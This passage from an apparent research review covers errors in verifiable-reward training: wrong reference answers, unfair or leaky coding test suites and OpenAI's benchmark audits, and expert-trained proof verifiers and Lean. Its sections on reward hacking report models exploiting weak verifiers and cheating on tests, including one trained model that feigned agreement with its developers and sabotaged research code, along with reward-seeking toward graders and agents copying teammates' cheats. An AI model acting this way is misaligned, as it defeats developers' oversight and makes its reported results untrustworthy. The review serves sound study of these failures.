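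Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 but the reference answer is 14, and the policy's eight answers are 12 three times, 14 four times and 9 once. The verifier rewards the four 14s, which each get an advantage of +1, while the other answers, including all the right ones, get −1. It has rewarded none of the three right answers and four of the five wrong ones, so J is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and more training makes the policy worse on that question. For any question with a wrong reference answer, J is minus the share of the policy's wrong answers that match the reference.

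An average over the whole data set can hide this. If 10% of reference answers are wrong, and 30% of the policy's wrong answers to those questions match them, the verifier rewards about 90% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. J is then 0.87 overall but −0.3 on every affected question. This may be why one correction method failed in Zhu and Kang's experiments even though they gave it the true error rate. The method assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, but training needs to change direction on the affected questions, and the method has no information about which ones they are.

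A wrong reference answer misleads the policy only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such labels active and the others inactive. The policy never earns a reward on a question with an inactive label, so J is 0 and the question is wasted. Wasting questions also hurts performance. With 800 training questions, the average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5% when 10% of the answers were replaced with text that the model would never produce, and 36.1% when half were.

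The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's experiments were the model's own most common mistakes, so the model matched them about as often as it could match any wrong answers. During training, it earned 149% more reward from them than from correct answers, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the worse data set was better.

But a negative J on every training question did not reduce test accuracy to zero. The test contained other questions, and the wrong answers to different questions have little in common. Training on wrong answers may also have rewarded some useful behaviour, such as giving a clear final answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the truth, so most of the reasoning behind them is sound. Training on right answers to some questions can also improve accuracy on others. When Yang and colleagues gave half of their questions wrong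 answers, accuracy rose on both halves early in training, and the mislabelled half fell behind only later.

The two sides may also disagree less about the results than about how to describe them. Researchers cite the study that reversed rewards on 40% of questions as evidence of robustness, but it found a loss of about four points on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang, who call noisy data destructive, trained with half the answers wrong and found a loss of a little over three points on the same test. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough. Whether a few points matter depends on how much it would cost to correct the answers.

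### Who can correct the reference answers

Fixing some errors does not require an expert. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matching rule with a 7-billion-parameter model that compares each answer with the reference. Such a model can recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar form, but it will still grade answers against the reference when the reference is wrong.

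Yang and colleagues correct a reference answer by replacing it with the policy's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and is becoming more frequent. When half the reference answers were wrong but inactive, this method raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. It relies on the policy usually being right, which becomes less likely as questions get harder. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

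A stronger model can help, but repairing a data set is harder than the task Zhu and Kang gave GPT-5 Pro. They wanted a set of only wrong answers, so if GPT-5 Pro wrongly listed an answer as valid, they only lost a usable question. When a developer wants a set of correct answers, the same mistake puts a new error into the training data. For the database questions, Zhu and Kang corrected the answers by hand, with one person checking another's work and a third settling disagreements. They did this for 600 questions, and a full training set can contain many thousands.

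## Coding tasks: tests that reject correct programs or accept wrong ones

In coding tasks, a test suite replaces the reference answer, but someone must still decide what every correct fix has to do. The people who wrote most of these tests were checking one particular fix and did not know that a model would train on them.

### How a test suite grades a repair

Most large collections of repair tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a problem in a post called an issue. A programmer proposes a change that fixes it, usually with new tests, and the project's maintainers accept the change. To turn this history into a task, researchers restore the code to its state before the fix and give it to a model together with the issue. The model edits the code without seeing the tests.

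A grading program then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and should still pass if the fix breaks nothing else. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. A developer can use this result as a score to evaluate a model or as a reward to train one.

Before accepting a task, researchers often check only that the original code fails the tests and the programmer's own fix passes them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check shows that a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct repair would earn it or that every wrong one would be rejected.

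OpenAI published two audits of coding tests in 2026. Both covered tests used to evaluate models, so they measured how often the tests were wrong but not what a model would learn from them.

### Narrow and wide tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains issues from 12 Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove its faulty tasks. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three engineers to each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This became a standard measure of coding ability, but by early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

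OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 problems (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 problems and too wide in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other faults.

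A narrow test accepts only one way of writing a correct fix. Suppose the issue is that a calendar program accepts events that end before they start. The original programmer fixes this by adding a function called `validate_dates`, and the test calls that function by name. A model that puts the same check inside an existing function has solved the problem, but it fails the test because `validate_dates` does not exist.

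A wide test checks for something not requested in the issue. Suppose the programmer also corrected a time-zone error while working on the calendar, and the tests cover both changes. A model given only the issue about impossible dates has no reason to change the time zones, so it fails even if it handles the dates correctly. One real task came from a change that fixed three issues, but the task description covered only one.

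The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model often failed. Unfair tests make models fail, so these problems will contain more unfair tests than the rest of SWE-bench Verified. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%.

Even that is higher than an earlier estimate by Brand and Denain (2025). In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, they examined 40 of the problems that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated to an error rate of 5% to 10% for the full benchmark. OpenAI had more reviewers on each problem, which may be why it found more faults.

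Some models still passed the unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 reproduced it from memorised release notes for the software. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Narrow tests favour models trained on the original fix, so higher scores partly reflected memorisation. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

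### Agents and engineers audit SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted less than five months. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to check this benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This is a share of all the public tasks, unlike the 59.4% in the earlier audit.

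An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each project's code, ran tests and studied why attempts had failed, repeating this several times. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks.

In the other review, five trained engineers looked at each task and formed their own opinion from the issue, the tests and the original fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks. The engineers were also more likely to notice tests that checked too little, choosing this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher.

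Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### When unfair tests supply the reward

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same faults in SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub tasks meant for training. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked whether each requirement in the fail-to-pass tests was fair. If either model flagged a requirement as possibly unfair, coding agents wrote alternative repairs that followed the issue but differed from the original fix in that detail. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a reasonable alternative. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were faulty.

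Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspected requirements without knowing the models' verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code settled what was required, so the models may have flagged somewhat too many.

Faulty tests were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct repairs in 74% of those the starting model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue, the model solved the corrected tasks about two more times in eight. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

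Dropping every task that the model never solves would do little to avoid the problem, because GRPO learns almost nothing from those tasks. The faulty tasks that affect the policy are the ones the model sometimes solves, and the filter leaves them in. In this experiment, they supplied 19.5% of the groups from which GRPO could learn.

One of these tasks asked for a warning that a feature would soon be removed, without specifying the wording. The hidden test required the original programmer's exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every attempt added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four of the other six failed only because their wording differed. GRPO therefore trained the policy to guess or remember the sentence.

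Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on tasks from other projects. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
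| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on one benchmark and 2.7 points higher on the other than training on the original tasks, although the two sets were about equally difficult for the starting model. Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no such gain on average. The differences are small, and the results of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run improved more than every original run when averaged over both benchmarks. The researchers used a later, repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks may still contain unfair tests, which the researchers assume affect all the training sets equally.

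### Wrong programs that pass

Wrong programs can also pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different repairs that passed the tests of their audited tasks. They found that 26.1% of the repairs were wrong because they broke something that had worked before, and could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposedly wrong repairs, one agreed that ten were wrong and the other agreed that twelve were.

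Wrong repairs have also reached the training data of a released model. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan (*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 2026) ran 873 of the repairs that differed from the known fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from that fix on a case that the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 judged about half of these differences harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and 6.9% of the 873 repairs wrong, but no person checked these verdicts.

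The two rates measure different things. Rajan counted repairs that mishandled the reported problem, while Zhang and colleagues counted damage to other parts of the program. A programmer who tests only the reported problem would miss that damage.

The number of wrong programs that pass the tests also depends on the model that writes them. Rajan gave models part of the correct fix and instructed them to write wrong repairs that would pass. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8%. A test suite that is adequate for the current policy may therefore be too weak for a better one.

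Training with tests that accept wrong programs does not always do measurable harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 250 short Python exercises, some rewarded using the original tests, about three per exercise, and others using about a hundred automatically generated tests per exercise. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the programs that only they accepted were actually wrong. But on new exercises, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher.

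The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and they did not become more common during training. The policy seems to have kept making its existing mistakes without learning to exploit the tests. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote extra tests for 143 of their audited tasks and found little effect. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs, but the difference between the last two rows of the table could be due to chance. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong repairs, so the scores could not have shown whether the policy was writing fewer of them.

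### When a model learns to satisfy the verifier

False positives are more dangerous when the same shortcut works on many tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two identical models on logic puzzles and changed only the verifier. Midway through training, the reward from the weak verifier began to exceed the model's score on a stricter check, and the gap kept growing. The gap stayed near zero when the stricter check was used as the reward.

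In the Python exercises, a wrong program could pass only the tests for its own exercise, so learning it earned no reward on the others. In the puzzles, one general shortcut earned the reward repeatedly. A positive J is enough when errors are random, but it offers little protection against such a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models and counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini used none at its lowest reasoning setting and 84 at its highest. The models without RLVR used none. This study covers only one kind of puzzle, but the pattern suggests another reason why weak verifiers do more harm on hard tasks, since a shortcut saves the most effort where a genuine solution is hardest to find.

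Models can also learn to cheat from examples. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned six models on recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating was possible, taken from Anthropic's own model training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims, feign agreement with its developers' goals and sabotage research code. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the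 model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

When the developers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. That misbehaviour therefore seems to come from learning to do something the model understands to be forbidden. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that the wrong programs in its experiment look like honest attempts, so there is less reason to expect the same effects from them. The Anthropic researchers also supplied the knowledge of cheating themselves, so their experiment shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

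### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn, more generally, to find out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because seeking reward and trying to do the task properly lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work.

To test whether a model follows its graders or its developer, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain harmless coding style and that the developer's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the percentage of programs in which the first copy uses the style minus the percentage for the second. For example, rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap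 of 50 points. A model that followed its developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the articles described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed close to zero. A late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. Such a model could score well on a safety test just by inferring what the test rewarded.

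To check their method, the researchers used models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to reward-hack. The grader gap was 86 points in one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. These results support the measure, but they do not show that faulty tests caused the trend in o3, because a model could learn to attend to its grader even if the grader were always right.

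Released models now differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures agents' cheating rates in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low scores show that a highly capable model need not cheat often, but the tracker's results are not enough to identify which differences in training are responsible.

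A low rate of cheating in one setting may not hold in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The cheating also carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

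### What engineers add to a test

Running a program shows whether it passes a test, but not whether the test is fair. To judge fairness, the engineers in OpenAI's audits had to know which requirements the issue had left unstated. Comparing the issue with the test was not enough, because programmers reasonably leave many things unsaid. For example, a competent programmer might be expected to start a function's name with `validate_` if every similar function in the calendar project did so, but requiring that name would be unfair if the project had no such pattern.

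Engineers also need to know how people use the software before they can judge whether two different programs are equivalent for those users. In one project, two repairs that word an error message differently may both be acceptable. In another, a second program may read that message and break if a single word changes.

Models can do much of the searching, but they are less reliable at writing replacement tests. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block wrong fixes also rejected the known correct fix. Developers can easily catch this error by running each new test on that fix. But a test that accepts the known fix may still reject other correct ones, and many of the unfair tests got into the benchmarks this way.

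The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro relied on engineers to repair it. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an automatic audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers rewrote instructions to match the tests and extended tests that checked too little. The maintainers repaired or removed 480 tasks in total, leaving 642 in the benchmark. Rajan reports that engineers spent 404 hours on this, or about 50 minutes for each task repaired or removed. Rajan then had a model attack 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark, and the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong program.

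Expert review can also miss faults that later become obvious. Three engineers examined each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet later reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems. The later reviewers knew that a capable model kept failing these problems, so they had good reason to suspect the tests. A working repair that fails the tests also shows exactly which requirement the issue left out, whereas someone who reads only the issue and the original fix has to imagine what other programmers might do.

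## DeepSeekMath-V2: mathematicians grading proofs to train a verifier

Unlike a program, a proof in ordinary mathematical language cannot be run against tests, and it often has no final answer to compare with a stored one. Good and bad attempts to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, end with the same conclusion, so a grader has to read the steps to tell them apart.

Problems with a final answer raise a related difficulty, because a wrong method can produce a right answer. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly reduces 16/62 to 1/2. A rule that checks only whether the final answer matches would give the first solution full reward and make the model more likely to use the method again.

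*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept other proofs with obvious flaws. The DeepSeek team therefore had experts grade proofs and trained a verifier on the grades. An earlier OpenAI project had paid people to grade solutions step by step.

### Labels on individual steps

For that project, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected solutions to competition problems from a version of GPT-4. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first wrong one. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. The resulting dataset,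 PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions.

The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the model had failed to detect, whereas labelling solutions with obvious errors would have improved the model little. In a simulation, choosing solutions at random required about 2.6 times as much data as this method.

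The reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08.

Lightman and colleagues used these scores to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, and the chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent school exams and competitions, it had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on whole solutions, mostly graded by their final answers. In a smaller experiment, one large model supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, and step labels still worked better, so knowing where a solution goes wrong helps even when the labels are equally accurate.

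The researchers did not train a policy against their reward model. They also measured success by final answers, so their main results don't show how often the chosen solutions were valid at every step. Later projects have produced step labels automatically or with formal tools, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly against a learned step-level judge can exploit the judge's errors, much as policies exploit other reward models.

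### Training a verifier on experts' grades

DeepSeek took 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads, tests for selecting national teams, and problems set after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. One of DeepSeek's models wrote the proofs. The model's first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise each proof several times.

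Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or serious gap got 0. A solution that cited a published theorem also had to prove it. Shao, Luo and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, how many proofs they graded or how often they agreed.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and gives a score of its own. In reinforcement learning, it earned

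score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The verifier earned a reward of 1 for matching the mathematicians' score exactly, 0.5 for being half a point off, and 0 for scoring a perfect proof as worthless or a worthless one as perfect. It also earned 0 if its output didn't follow a fixed format. It never saw a reference solution, because the researchers wanted it to find faults in proofs of open problems too, where none exists.

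This reward does not depend on the verifier's reasons. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier earns full reward for answering 0.5, even if it overlooks the real fault and invents another. A model using such feedback to repair its own proofs would waste effort on steps that were already sound.

### Grading the criticisms

To close the loophole, DeepSeek had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well. They checked whether each reported fault existed and whether the faults justified the score, again using 0, 0.5 and 1. DeepSeek trained a second verifier on these grades, then multiplied its assessment into the first verifier's reward:

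reward = format × score reward × quality of the criticism

Suppose a proof divides by x − 1 without treating x = 1 separately, is otherwise sound, and receives 0.5 from the expert. Under DeepSeek's rules, and with a second verifier that applies them correctly, five possible analyses would earn:

| Analysis | Score reward | Quality of the criticism | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing case and gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
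| Invents a different fault and gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the missing case, invents another fault and gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds the missing case but gives 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no fault and gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the last factor, the invented fault in the second row would have received full reward. Averaging the two factors instead of multiplying them would still have given it a reward of 0.5.

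The odd result in the last row arises because the second verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. An analysis that misses the gap therefore receives twice the reward of one that finds it but judges it too harshly. The second verifier lowers the reward for invented faults but not for missed ones, so the penalty for missing a fault comes entirely from the expert's score.

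With the extra factor, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted experts' scores as accurately as before. But the second verifier produced both quality figures, and the first had just been trained to get high scores from it. Some of the rise could come from exploiting the second verifier's mistakes, as policies did with the proxies in Gao and colleagues' study. New expert grades of the analyses would show how much of the improvement was real.

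### Training a model to write proofs and admit their faults

DeepSeek next used the verifier as the reward model for a generator, the policy that writes proofs. When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

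The self-assessment score is again the product of two factors: how closely the generator's score matches the verifier's, and how good its criticisms are. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator receives 0.24 for explaining the flaw correctly and nothing for rating the proof correct. If the verifier gives it 0.5, the generator receives a total of 0.62 for an accurate self-assessment and 0.50 for rating the proof perfect. The generator receives the highest reward when it finds and fixes its mistakes before answering.

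This rewards honesty only as far as the verifier can recognise it. Suppose the verifier misses a flaw and scores the proof 1. The generator earns the full 1.00 if it also scores the proof 1, but at most 0.88 if it points out the flaw and scores the proof 0.5.

### Replacing the experts' labels

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier needed new graded proofs to keep up. Grading them by hand took longer as the problems got harder. DeepSeek first gave its annotators several of the verifier's analyses to draw their attention to possible faults. The researchers noticed that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one, and that running the verifier more often made it more likely to catch a real fault. They used both observations to automate the labelling:

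1. The verifier analyses each proof several times, independently.
2. The second verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

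Suppose six of eight analyses score a proof 1 and the other two score it 0, and the rule requires two valid analyses. If the second verifier confirms both criticisms, the label is 0, although most analyses found nothing wrong. If it rejects both, the label is 1. If it confirms only one, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely. Shao, Luo and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figures.

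Repeated checking helps when the verifier sometimes notices an error. If it has a 10% chance of catching a certain error, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if it never recognises a type of error, more analyses make no difference. A proof with that error gets a label of 1, and the verifier trains on that label and learns to accept the same error.

Under these rules, such proofs would never reach an expert, because experts see only cases in which the automatic checks conflict, and here the checks all agree. The second verifier would not catch the errors either, because it does not check for missed faults. Once the automatic label replaces the expert's score, the reward does not penalise an error that every analysis misses. To catch these errors, experts would have to examine a sample of the proofs labelled 1, much as Moya and colleagues recommend for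 other verifiers.

### Missed errors, by models and by experts

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that missed errors are the main weakness of model verifiers. Strong and weak models accepted similar shares of correct proofs but differed greatly in how many wrong ones they rejected. A majority vote over repeated checks hardly helped, because most checks may miss the same subtle error. Rejecting a proof if any check found a fault worked much better.

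Their best method first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, it raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Repeated checking also takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues estimate that a system that checks each candidate proof 64 times, as DeepSeek's did on the hardest problems, can make thousands of model calls to solve one olympiad problem.

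The experts' grades were wrong in places too. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that experts had graded as correct but a model had rejected:

| Model | Cases reviewed | Critical error that the experts missed | Minor fault | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

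These cases are all disagreements, so they don't measure the experts' overall error rate in grading. They do show that a strong model's objection is worth checking even when an expert has approved the proof. An expert who checked the weakest model's objections would spend nearly all that time on ones with no substance.

A later project also used expert grades as the training signal. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier with about 35 billion parameters, trained with GRPO and rewarded for analyses that agree with experts' findings. It accepts a proof only if the proof passes all eight separate checks. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was 82.1 out of 100, well above that of GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

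### What the competition results show about needing experts

For its hardest tests, DeepSeek began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and analysed each 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the final proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, the model solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and the other with minor errors. It scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. It also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

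The experts' grades on the competition proofs are better evidence than DeepSeek's comparison with other companies' models on 91 problems of its own. In that comparison, the final verifier graded the proofs, and DeepSeek's generator, unlike the other models, had been trained to satisfy verifiers of that kind. The experts worked for DeepSeek, but their verdicts were not used as the reward for training the generator.

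The results show that a developer can stop paying experts to grade every new proof once it has a verifier trained on their earlier grades, but not how many of those grades it needs. DeepSeek did not compare automatic labels with expert labels in otherwise identical training runs, so it is also unknown how much using automatic labels reduces performance, if at all.

Olympiad problems are also a favourable case, because they have known solutions of a few pages and a trained reader can usually tell whether an attempt is valid. A research proof can run to hundreds of pages and depend on other recent results, and few people may be qualified to read it. A verifier trained on olympiad proofs may miss kinds of errors that its graders never had to mark.

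### What a proof checker settles

Nobody has to grade the steps of a formal proof in Lean, because Lean's kernel, its central program, checks every inference. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly the work needed to write formal proofs has fallen. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

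Developers can also use Lean as a verifier in training. Seed-Prover, a formal system, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language. Unlike DeepSeek's verifier, Lean makes almost no mistakes, but someone must first write the problem as a formal statement. DeepSeek's verifier can use the original wording.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily that can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious first attempt to state this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because a = b = c = 0 is a solution, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

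This slip would come to light because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the writer had corrected the zeros but added a condition that n must be divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof of a special case that Fermat could prove. Someone who knows the theorem would have to notice the extra condition.

Checking the statement can take seconds or months, depending on the definitions behind it. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has more than 100,000 definitions, which experts check before adding them. A statement that uses only these definitions is usually short. For newer or more specialised subjects, mathlib may lack the necessary definitions. According to the Xena post, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code, not counting any proof.

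The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is a larger example. The original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present a formal version from the company Axiom, 43.1 million lines long, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They say the work uncovered a problem in a published argument. The definitions needed to understand the formal version's main statement take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

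The post argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is the proof Axiom's system found. A mistaken definition would probably have made the statement false, and so impossible to prove. This is reasonable evidence for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, but much weaker for an open problem, where an unexpectedly easy proof might mean that somebody wrote down the wrong problem.

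### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Qualified people would need far longer to read all the manuscripts.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted another 14 papers that needed repairs within the first few days, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI had warned in the collection's description that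 "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. In a formal proof, Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with a sign error like this one. But the Xena post points out that code attached to a paper need not prove the paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it had, but a reader who saw only that the paper "has a Lean proof" could easily think so.

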